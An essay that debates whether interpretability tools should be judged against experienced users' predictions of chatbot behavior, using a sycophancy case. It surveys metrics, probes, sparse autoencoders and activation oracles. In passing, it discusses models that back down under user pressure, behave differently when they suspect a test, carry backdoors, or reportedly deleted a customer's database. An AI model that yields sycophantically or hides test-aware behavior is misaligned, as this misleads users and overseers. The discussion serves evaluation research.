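# Should Interpretability Tools Be Tested Against Experienced Users' Predictions of Model Behavior?

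## What is being compared

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model produces its outputs by studying the computation inside it. Interpretability tools are methods that read or analyze a model's internal activity and turn it into something a person can use. People can also learn to predict a model's behavior without looking inside it. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day for a year can often guess what it will do next, and so can an experienced red-teamer (a person who deliberately looks for inputs on which a model behaves badly). Should a tool have to predict a model's behavior better than these people do before anyone accepts that the tool explains that behavior?

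In a hypothetical conversation, a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and the chatbot correctly answers Canberra. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" but gives no argument or evidence. The chatbot may stay with Canberra, or apologize and switch to Sydney. Researchers treat the switch as a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user at the expense of the truth. The task is to predict, before the chatbot replies, whether it will back down.

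### Four predictors

A long-time user remembers many such exchanges. Much of what the user has learned from them is tacit knowledge, which helps the user guess well but is hard to put fully into words. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven commercial models about 760,000 times, with and without an objection from the user, and found that which models yield depends on how the objection is worded. On short moral questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without an objection when the user stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence, but only 5 points more often when the user voiced a hesitant doubt. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the doubt. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the calculation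 when challenged and fix its errors, while Haiku 4.5, faced with a contrary opinion, dropped right answers more readily than wrong ones. These controlled replays don't show whether daily users learn such patterns, but a person who works with Haiku every day has had the chance to.

A base rate is a much cruder forecast. It is the share of past cases in which the chatbot backed down, applied to every new case. Using one requires no understanding of the model, though somebody has to count the right cases, and a base rate from one setting can be badly wrong in another. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, put the objection from the Canberra conversation, word for word, to four small open models that had just answered multiple-choice questions. When the models could write a reply before settling on a final answer, they abandoned between 3.6% and 19.7% of their correct answers, depending on the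 model, the questions and the permitted length of the reply. One of them, OLMo-2 7B, never changed its answer when it had to respond at once, but gave up 19.7% of its correct answers when it could write at length. The rate also depends on what the objection says. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while false counter-claims reversed 13–27.5% of the initially correct ones.

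A language model that reads the transcript has only the text of the conversation and what it learned in training about how chatbots behave. It might estimate a 10% chance that the answer will change, because the fact is well known and the objection has no substance. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used such a reader as the standard that interpretability tools had to beat. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript from another model and estimated the probability that a particular edit to the prompt would change that model's behavior.

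An interpretability tool supplies evidence from inside the chatbot. Lee, for instance, recorded each model's internal activity just before its first answer, before the user had objected, and trained a probe (a small statistical classifier) to tell from that activity whether the model would later back down. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) describes a search through eight models for a single pattern of internal activity that goes with giving in. A probe gives a forecast directly, but most tools produce a list of scores or a paragraph of text that a person or a language model has to turn into a prediction. So comparing "the tool" with "the user" usually means comparing a reader who has the tool's output with a person who has experience instead.

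### What they see and what they predict

Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, which in the Canberra conversation are three short messages. White-box access adds the internals, mainly the activations, which are the numbers a model computes at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). OLMo-2 7B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Predictions from the user, the base rate and the transcript reader all rely on black-box access.

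The prediction can take two forms. Forward simulation means predicting a model's output on a new input. A user who predicts the outcomes of 20 new conversations and gets 14 right scores 70%. Counterfactual simulation means predicting how the output changes when somebody edits a given input. For example, if the chatbot backed down over Canberra, the user might predict whether it would still have done so had the objection been only "Are you sure?" Since a chatbot's replies vary from run to run, the correct answer is a change in how often it backs down. If it backs down in 24 of 30 runs with the full objection and in 6 of 30 with the shorter one, the rate drops by 60 percentage points, and a user who predicted that the edit would matter was right.

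Anyone who can rerun the chatbot can look at the result instead of forecasting it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own test, but they defend the test as a stand-in for questions that rerunning a model can't answer, such as whether it took a conversation to be a test without saying so.

### Keeping score

Accuracy is the share of predictions that come true, and on its own it can mislead. If the chatbot backs down in 90 of 100 conversations, a predictor that always answers "yes, it will back down" scores 90% without identifying any of the 10 in which it holds firm. A user who spots 8 of those 10 but wrongly expects the chatbot to hold firm in 12 of the others scores 86%, even though the constant predictor can't tell the conversations apart and the user can. Accuracy can also mislead when backing down is rare. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave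 up 13.6% of its correct answers in one of Lee's runs, so always predicting "it won't back down" would have scored 86.4%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) removes this advantage. It is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of backing down to a randomly chosen conversation in which the chatbot backed down than to a randomly chosen one in which it held firm, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the example above, "always yes" ties on every pair and scores 0.5, while the user scores about 0.83.

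AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a predictor can score well with probabilities that are all far too low. Checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen, reveals this error. If the chatbot backs down in 7 of the 10 conversations to which a user gave 70%, the user is well calibrated at that level. But good calibration doesn't prove insight. If the chatbot backs down in 90 of 100 conversations, a user who forecasts 90% for every one is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Scoring rules, which are formulas that grade a stated probability against what happened, reward both calibration and the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

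The baseline is the predictor that a tool has to beat. Uplift is the gain in a predictor's accuracy when it also sees the tool's output. If a transcript reader is right 70% of the time alone and 74% with a tool, the uplift is 4 percentage points. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase procedure for measuring this. The predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer and the edited input, and makes a forecast. It then sees the same material with an explanation added and forecasts again, so only the explanation has changed.

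How good a tool looks depends heavily on the baseline. Lee's baseline was the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, which is part of the output and requires no access to the internals. For Qwen3-4B with full replies, confidence alone predicted backing down with an AUROC of 0.797, and confidence together with the probe reached 0.841. Comparing the combined figure only with a base rate, which scores 0.5, would make the probe look much more useful than it was, because most of the gain came from confidence. Adding the probe improved predictions in three of four runs, with no detectable improvement in the smallest, and the probe alone never significantly beat confidence. The probe was therefore a modest success if the aim was to improve on confidence, but a failure if the aim was to replace it.

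### The tools

Gradient attribution scores each word of the input by how much a tiny change in the numbers that represent it would shift the relative probability of two answers, here Canberra and Sydney. High scores on the words of the objection would suggest that the objection is driving the reply. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tried both plain gradients and a refinement called relevance patching.

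The logit lens takes the activations at a middle layer and sends them straight to the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores give a rough list of what the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. If "Sydney" appeared near the top of the list before the reply had begun, that would be a warning sign.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A person or a language model then labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and writing a short description, such as "user disagrees". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that the features can leave unpredictable gaps and that labeling is sometimes difficult.

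Circuit tracing follows how features influence one another, layer by layer, from the prompt to the reply, and produces a diagram for that single prompt. A researcher might find a path in the diagram from "user disagrees" through "apology" to "Sydney". This would be a mechanistic explanation in the full sense, since it would explain the behavior by the internal parts and steps that produce it.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on models that play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle could sometimes name the word. In the Canberra case, one could ask the oracle whether the model is about to change its answer. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an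 oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text, in which case the answer would contain no information that the transcript reader didn't already have.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One writes a description of an activation, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions can contain false details, though they usually keep to the right theme. For example, a passage about a historical dynasty may produce a description that names a king the passage never mentions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that even a description that passes the usual checks may be wrong about what the activation represents. An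 activation described as the model's belief that it is being tested might only reflect the artificial style of test prompts.

### Simulatability and the three answers

The idea of judging explanations by prediction is older than most of these tools. Researchers call the property being tested simulatability, a term whose meaning has changed. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, applied it to models so simple that a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Modern language models are all far too complex for this.

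The current idea of simulatability goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which proposed both the forward and counterfactual simulation tasks without using the word "simulatability". In the forward task, people see an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the counterfactual task, people also see the output and must say what would have to change for the model to produce a different one. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) applied the term, calling a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. It also gave the counterfactual task its current form, in which the researcher edits the input and the person predicts the result, and it tested people before and after showing them explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen,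 Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to language models' explanations of their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and the explanation has misled the reader if it does not.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a human benchmark. For experiments with experts on real tasks, they described "an important baseline": how well explanations written by people help other people do the task. This standard is less demanding than requiring a tool to beat an experienced user's forecasts, because it compares one explanation with another.

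Prediction remains one of several stated aims of interpretability research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or to accomplish other practical goals, such as controlling it. Under this definition, knowledge that helps people control a network could count as understanding even if it doesn't help them predict its behavior.

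One view is that an interpretability tool should have to help people predict a chatbot's behavior better than a long-time user can. If a person with no access to the internals predicts the Canberra exchange better than someone using the tool, there is not yet enough reason to say that the tool explains the behavior. Another view is that prediction is the wrong test, because the tool is meant to show why the chatbot backs down, and a correct account of the cause may not improve a prediction that experienced users already get right. A third view keeps the prediction test but compares tools with automated predictors, such as the base rate and the transcript reader, instead of with people.

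## The case for requiring tools to beat experienced users

The demand that interpretability tools beat long-time users rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A person who understands how a model produces a behavior should predict that behavior better than the same person would without the understanding.
2. People with long experience of a model already predict much of its behavior, cheaply and without looking inside it.
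3. A costly tool that adds nothing to those predictions has not shown that it gives anyone understanding.

A tool that fails to beat experienced users' predictions might still provide understanding that no test has yet revealed, but the burden of proof is on those who claim it does. Until the tool passes, nobody has to take its explanations on trust.

The premises require a tool to add something to an experienced user's forecasts, which is easier than beating the user. Lee's probe added information to the model's own confidence in most runs but never significantly beat it. A tool that compared with an experienced user in the same way would fail a test that required it to beat the user, yet it would still meet the third premise. The test that best fits the argument therefore measures how much a tool improves an experienced user's forecasts.

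### Whether understanding should improve prediction

The first premise is attractive because testing predictions can expose explanations that merely sound right. Suppose a tool's output suggests that the chatbot abandons its answer, Canberra, because the objection activates an "apology" feature. Then the chatbot should usually keep its answer in other conversations where the feature stays inactive. If these predictions fail, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Zhong and colleagues warn that without such a check, an evaluation can reward a plausible explanation that doesn't improve prediction.

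*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2021 case in which researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found a compelling pattern. On a different dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. Using the first pattern to predict the neuron's activity on the second dataset would have revealed the mistake immediately.

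Some mechanistic interpretability researchers already hold their own work to a predictive standard. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between researchers, discusses testing an explanation of part of a model by replacing that part with simple code that does what the explanation claims, then measuring how much of the model's performance remains. One example was induction heads, components that supposedly continue a repeated sequence the way it continued last time. The participants guessed that code strictly following this rule would recover only 10–20% of what the heads contribute.

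The participants disagreed about how much of a model's performance an explanation should capture. One wanted about 99% for a whole model, roughly estimating that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe something no better than GPT-3.5. Such an explanation might cover grammar and common facts but leave out whatever made the newer model more capable or more dangerous. Another replied that the important differences probably lie in a few places, so an explanation could be useful without being nearly complete.

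There are also reasons to doubt the premise. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the behavior of an advanced AI agent may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nothing predicts it faster than running the agent in its environment. In that case, a person could correctly understand every part of the agent and still be unable to work out what the whole will do. *Position* (2026), which favors behavioral tests, makes the milder point that mechanistic analysis can support strong claims about causes inside a system, but that these findings are hard to turn into general descriptions of how the system behaves elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) holds that safety-critical uses require knowledge of the mechanism as well as a description of the behavior.

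These objections weaken the premise but don't refute it. An explanation that doesn't improve any predictions would be hard to distinguish from a story. But it seems unfair to expect improvement on an arbitrary list of questions, since an account of the apology feature might help a researcher predict what happens when they switch the feature off, but be of very little help in predicting future conversations.

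### What long use teaches

In *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*, Buck Shlegeris (2022), then at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, urged more people to study language models through their behavior alone. Shlegeris compared this to studying people through psychology rather than neuroscience. An investigator would write a lot of text with a model's help and learn its quirks. They would also run small experiments, such as checking whether models of different sizes correctly complete "Grass is green, egg yolk is". They would change parts of a text to see how the model's predictions shift, and look for natural-looking text that makes it do something very strange.

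Shlegeris expected this skill to help people write prompts, demonstrate dangerous tendencies, and find inputs that lead a model to misbehave so that developers can train against them. It would also help interpretability researchers, because people with the skill could tell them which behaviors need explaining. Shlegeris was willing to fund people to develop the skill for at least a few months, so acquiring it would cost some money, but much less than a large research program.

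A commenter, William_S, suggested using predictions to check whether the months had been well spent. An investigator could predict, without looking at any results, which tasks a model will manage in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The investigator could also predict that models will reach a given score on one task before they reach a given score on another. Or the investigator could predict what percentage of a model's replies to a prompt will have a certain property, then generate many replies and count. In the Canberra case, a user might predict that 40% of replies will switch to Sydney, then check that figure against a hundred new replies.

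Shlegeris thought such exercises reasonable but "maybe too hard and high-level" for much of what an investigator should learn, such as how much less reliably a model repeats a name from 100 tokens ago than one from 50 tokens ago. The kind of question chosen would largely decide who wins a contest between users and a tool. Ordinary users see many apologies but don't count the tokens between names in a chat. A researcher who has studied the components that copy names might do better on the name question, but so would a black-box investigator who had already run the experiment.

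*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) defends prompting as a behavioral science in its own right. It distinguishes prompt engineering, the search for whatever wording works best, from prompt science, which uses inputs and outputs to discover and confirm regularities. One of its examples is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Through careful prompting, other researchers found that a model could decode text in such a cipher but had trouble encoding it. The model also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with other shifts. A person who knows this can predict which ciphers will cause trouble, and even guess why, without access to the model's internals.

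Holtzman and Tan also argue that prompting has revealed abilities nobody knew to look for, while interpretability has largely confirmed hypotheses researchers already held. This is strong support for black-box knowledge but weaker support for tacit knowledge. Prompt science has to make falsifiable claims, and the cipher result came from controlled comparisons that anyone can look up, so a newcomer could learn it from the right papers without prior experience.

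OpenAI's in-house testers come closer to the experienced user of the second premise. They are model designers who spend a lot of time with each new model before its release, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". In April 2025 they tried an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that proved noticeably more sycophantic. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and concluded that the testers had sensed a blind spot in its other measurements.

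Experienced testers warned of a problem that the numbers didn't show, but their warning was vague. They did not flag sycophancy as such, and some were more concerned about tone and style. A feeling that something is off can justify a delay, but it doesn't predict which conversations will go wrong, and there is no obvious way to score it against a tool.

### Knowing the model or knowing the world

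Some apparent knowledge of a model may be knowledge of the subject the model is writing about. For example, someone might take the scene in *Julius Caesar* in which Caesar decides to go to the Senate, change his last line so that he stays at home, and ask GPT-4 to continue. According to an argument posted online in March 2023, when GPT-4 was new, a person who wants to predict whether Caesar survives should study Shakespeare's plays, Early Modern English and the politics of the late Roman Republic, and learning about transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-4, won't help. The reasoning is that training pushes a model's output toward the patterns in its training text, so as the model improves, predicting its output becomes more like predicting the text. This claim covers only single prompts. According to the same argument, a person who wants to understand the model's behavior across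 all prompts should study the architecture.

If this is right, the person whose predictions a tool must beat on the Caesar prompt may be a Shakespeare scholar who has never used GPT-4. But in the Canberra conversation, knowing the capital of Australia predicts only the chatbot's first answer. Whether the chatbot will abandon that answer when a user objects without giving a reason probably depends more on the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Critics of the argument raised the general point that later training matters. They also listed oddities that a knowledge of literature wouldn't predict, such as models that get stuck repeating themselves or that struggle with puns because of how software cuts words into tokens.

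One critic added a thought experiment about a model that estimates how likely it is that its input comes from its training data. Whenever the estimate falls below 1 in 100,000, the model puts 99% of its probability on the meaningless token "Xf", and otherwise it predicts normally. If the estimates are well calibrated, real training text will almost never trigger the rule, so the rule will barely lower the model's average score in training. Neither a person who had read all the training data nor a long-time user whose conversations all resembled it would expect the "Xf" output. The second premise is therefore most secure for the kinds of situations that users have already met, but safety researchers often worry about situations that nobody has met.

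### The dispute over LLM whisperers

The strongest claims for tacit knowledge concern a loose online community of "LLM whisperers", who spend long hours in exploratory conversation with models. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, is a central figure whose Loom interface generates several continuations of the same text and lets the user explore them as branches. Using Loom should teach a person more about the range of a model's behavior than ordinary chat does. William_S similarly recommended showing several samples per prompt, because a single reply may be unusually good or bad by chance.

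Some of what this community shared has held up. When two copies of Claude talk freely for long enough, they tend to move from discussing consciousness to effusive gratitude and then to something close to silence. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, both recall seeing such transcripts online before they encountered the behavior in their own work. Fish had assumed that it took a lot of steering, but it then appeared consistently in experiments Fish had designed to steer the models as little as possible.

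Bowman also tried to reproduce another kind of transcript from the same part of the internet, apocalyptic prophecy in the style of a computer terminal, but got almost none. This suggests that a striking transcript is a poor guide to how a model behaves for other people. It doesn't show that the transcripts were unrepresentative of the conversations they came from, because Bowman's prompts imitated the originals without copying them exactly.

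Sceptics want more evidence than transcripts. In one forum discussion, a critic asked where to find whisperers who could get better code or better art out of these systems than anyone else, and complained that the community mostly shows models saying weird things. Another participant considered the approach a holdover from the early days of language models, when a clever prompt made an enormous difference to quality and developers had not yet trained models to be helpful by default. A defender cited jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but had no examples ready. The defender also credited the whisperers with the explanation that some users get poor results because they treat the model with hostility. An experiment could test that explanation, but it would be much harder to test a further speculation from the same circle, that Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a customer's database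 on purpose because it was angry.

Code and art are an odd test of this skill, because a person might forecast a model's behavior very well and still be a mediocre programmer. A participant in another discussion made a more relevant demand, asking whether anyone in the community had tried to falsify its ideas or would offer "some kind of bold bet". People replied with general expectations about future models, but nobody offered a bet with a date or a number. William_S's exercises would produce such bets, and a whisperer could do most of them in an afternoon.

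Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes a position between the two camps in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks that people who care deeply about the welfare of models often have "unique and vital insights", even when they seem to be talking gibberish, but also worries that these people may mistake one of a model's many masks for the true model. Someone who always approaches a model with the same patience and curiosity sees only a narrow sample of its behavior. They may predict very well how it will behave toward them, but badly how it will behave toward a hurried stranger.

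### Whether costly tools add anything

The third premise rests on the record of mechanistic research, which Hendrycks and Hiscott consider very poor. They cite a 2023 project in which DeepMind studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to handle a specific task, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and that Google DeepMind cut back its mechanistic work in March 2025.

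Hendrycks and Hiscott argue from principle that a model can't be compressed into a short explanation without losing detail. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. The lost detail is mostly about rare cases, which is where the risks often are. They also use the idea of tacit knowledge, though for a different purpose than in the second premise. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, and they infer from this that an AI's reasons are just as unlikely to fit into a neat series of steps. That counts against tidy explanations from experienced users as much as against those from tools. Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they favor representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing individual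 ones.

A researcher who gave up mechanistic interpretability after six months reached a similar conclusion. In an essay about leaving, the researcher wrote that model internals had turned out to be very messy, that the field could not agree on what a feature is, and that analyzing neurons leaves out the tools and other software that now surround the model in deployed systems. The researcher moved to what they called "prosaic interpretability", which builds up general rules from experiments without starting from a theory of how networks work. A favorite example was the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" from its training text often fails to learn that B is A.

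A commenter objected that this is behavioral science and has little to do with internals. The commenter also mentioned a prominent mechanistic researcher's view that the curse is obvious to anyone who understands the mechanisms. The essay's author accepted the first point and said that the real goal was to understand how inputs map to outputs. As for the second, a result can easily seem obvious once somebody else has published it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticizes mechanistic work for usually following the discovery of a phenomenon instead of anticipating it. Its example is grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has memorized its training examples. Researchers saw this happen before they looked inside the network for the cause.

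More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reported that none of the interpretability tools in the test by Karvonen and colleagues helped a language model forecast better than it did from the transcript alone.

The third premise refers to costly tools, but a free tool that improves no forecast has also failed to show that it gives understanding. Cost matters to the separate decision of whether to fund the tool. One of the sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* was happy to subsidize methods that can't yet compete, provided that researchers eventually make the comparison. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* instead favors methods with a clear path from analysis to better models. A tool could offer that path without improving an experienced user's forecasts.

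### Who asks for a contest with people

None of these writers proposes requiring tools to beat experienced users. William_S comes closest, with a way to score people's predictions, but the proposal doesn't compare them with a tool's. Shlegeris wants black-box investigators to work alongside interpretability researchers, and Holtzman and Tan call the two approaches complementary, like psychology and neuroscience. The Shakespeare argument supports asking a subject expert what a model will do, but it doesn't include a scored comparison. In the dispute over whisperers, the sceptics demand results from the whisperers but not from the tools.

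Those who do want tools compared with an alternative propose alternatives other than experienced users. Zhong and colleagues score tools by how much they improve on black-box baselines, and Karvonen and colleagues compare tools with their transcript reader. Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize sparse autoencoders for losing to a simple baseline, and the sceptics in the 2023 dialogue want a comparison with "other methods".

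Requiring tools to beat experienced users therefore means combining William_S's test of people with these tests of tools. Adding people makes sense only if they know something about a model that an easy-to-run automated predictor misses. The unease of OpenAI's testers suggests that they sometimes do, but this evidence comes from a single release, and nobody there wrote down a forecast.

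## The case against judging tools by output prediction

There are four separate arguments that output prediction is not a good test of interpretability tools. They apply whether a tool is compared with an experienced user or an automated predictor.

### Running the model

In a forum discussion of research standards, one commenter objected to scoring interpretability by predictive accuracy. The commenter argued that researchers really want to know whether a model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of its own, but can't make gradual progress on that question. In the commenter's view, they therefore settle for predicting behavior, which they could do perfectly well by running the model.

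A person who has a model's weights can compute the exact probability of any reply without understanding how the model answers a question about a country's capital. Since perfect prediction doesn't require understanding, predicting outputs can't be the only purpose of interpretability tools.

Running a model only reveals what it does on the inputs that somebody tries. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a tester who runs it on a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) looks for ways to estimate such probabilities in small language models. One approach is to search for inputs that produce the rare output. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use the model's internals beat plain random sampling.

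The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since made random sampling the standard that its methods have to match or beat. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester who only ran the model would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to measure it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million runs in all.

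A long-time user is in the same position as the tester, but with a smaller sample. Even 100,000 conversations reveal little about behavior that occurs once in a billion. An accuracy score would hide this weakness almost completely. As *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, the trivial guess that an event won't happen is already extremely accurate when the event is that rare.

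ARC's own results are for networks far simpler than those behind chatbots. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates a simple network's average output from its weights, without running it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. But these networks had random weights and no training. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents a trained model with just 432 parameters, which finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that model's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as sampling does. ARC also doesn't expect people to be able to read its explanations, which could be as large as the network itself.

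Running the model can also be dangerous. Developers should not test whether an agent will delete a customer's database by running the agent on the real one. They can use a copy instead, but then they have to assume that the agent would behave the same way with the original.

### When behavior gives no evidence

That assumption fails if a model reacts to being tested. Suppose the chatbot stays with Canberra in every trial because an objection with no argument looks like a test for sycophancy. It would switch to Sydney for an anxious student with homework due. If it never mentions the test, its transcripts will look like those of a chatbot that resists pressure from everyone.

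Interpretability tools seem most valuable when a model might be deceiving its testers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that outward behavior is unreliable evidence when testers are looking for deceit. He compared relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but can't be trusted. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would probably find tendencies to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses in a model's safeguards. He expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years.

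Experienced users are badly placed to detect what a model doesn't show in its output, because their skill depends on feedback. They can see within seconds whether a chatbot apologizes as they predicted, but they never find out whether it has silently taken the conversation for a test. Another thousand conversations may therefore make them more confident in their guesses about such hidden states without making those guesses any better.

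The people who build tools also lack this feedback. If a tool describes an activation as the model's belief that it is being tested, no transcript can confirm the description. Accepting the tool anyway, on the grounds that behavior gives no evidence, would exempt it from the only kind of check available.

A better response is to test what each explanation implies. If the chatbot holds firm because it suspects a test, it should back down more often once researchers remove the signs of a test from the conversation. If it simply resists pressure, removing them should make little difference. These are predictions about outputs, and researchers can check them by running the model. Researchers can also train a hidden objective into a model and see whether auditors find it.

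Sharkey and colleagues have much the same worry, and it leads them to make prediction a goal. They argue that no finite set of behavioral tests can fully capture what a model will do in unforeseen circumstances, and that predicting this is difficult, "arguably impossible", without understanding the model's internals. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it misbehave when a particular trigger appears. They hope that knowing the mechanism would help researchers predict when the model will misbehave, even if no test has included the trigger.

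They also describe a more ambitious kind of prediction. If researchers could list every component of a network and found none related to bioweapons, they could predict that the model probably can't explain how to make one. No amount of chatting with the model would justify the same confidence. Current methods can't produce such a list for a large model, but the aim is still to predict behavior. The lack of behavioral evidence is therefore a good reason to test tools' predictions in unfamiliar situations, where experienced users have little to go on, rather than to stop using predictions as a test.

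### Causes and forecasts

An explanation can be right about the cause of a behavior and still be useless for predicting it. Suppose the chatbot backs down in 24 of 30 conversations, but in only 6 of 30 when a researcher switches off its "user disagrees" feature. The feature clearly contributes to the behavior. But if it becomes active every time a user objects, someone who has read the objection learns nothing from being told the feature is active, so the explanation provides no uplift.

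The reverse can happen too, and *StefanHex's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, gives a geometric reason. The direction in a model's activations that best predicts whether a statement is true usually differs from the direction the model uses to represent truth. For example, if activations were made of only two numbers, a true statement might add (1, 0) and a false one subtract it. An unrelated feature, the formality of the wording, might add (1.2, 1.6) for formal statements and subtract it for informal ones.

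A probe that follows the truth direction reads only the first number, so it mistakes a false but formal statement, which gives −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, for a true one. A better probe takes 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second. Formality cancels out, since 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 0, and the result is 0.8 for every true statement and −0.8 for every false one. This probe is always right, yet it doesn't follow the direction that the model uses for truth. A researcher who pushed the activation along the probe's direction, hoping to make the model treat a statement as true, would also make the model treat it as less formal.

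How much this matters depends on what scientific theories are for. Scientific realists hold that a successful theory is at least roughly true, and that the unobservable things it describes, such as electrons, really exist. Instrumentalists treat a theory as an instrument for predicting observations and see no need to believe anything more about it. Ptolemy's astronomy had each planet moving on a small circle whose center moved around a larger one. It predicted the planets' positions fairly well for centuries, although no such circles exist. An instrumentalist could recommend it as long as the predictions were good enough, whereas a realist would say it never explained why the planets move as they do. By the same reasoning, an instrumentalist has no complaint about the better probe and can judge tools and experienced users by the same scores. A realist also wants to know whether the model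 contains the parts a tool describes.

Mechanistic interpretability tends toward realism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, which must be causal, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning it refers to things that actually exist in the network. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), holds that a good explanation answers a "why" question and uncovers the network's internal structure.

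A realist would naturally test by intervention, changing one internal part, leaving the rest alone and watching the output. In the Canberra case, the researcher would replay the conversation with the "user disagrees" feature switched off and count how often the chatbot still backed down. Switching off unrelated features would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. Asking the chatbot about other subjects would show whether the change had simply damaged it.

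Researchers can also amplify a feature. Amodei recalls Golden Gate Claude, a version of an Anthropic model with its Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified. The model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Interventions can also test a chain of steps. Amodei explains that when somebody asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which leads to "Austin". If this is right, replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model should change the answer to Sacramento.

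Interventions are harder to interpret than these examples suggest. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point out that changing a feature often affects several behaviors at once, and that the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features can also seem to control the same behavior, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause. In one case they cite, a feature for refusing requests, which researchers found by studying chat conversations, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Golden Gate Claude has another limitation, because turning a feature far above its normal level shows what the feature can do, which may not be what it does in everyday use.

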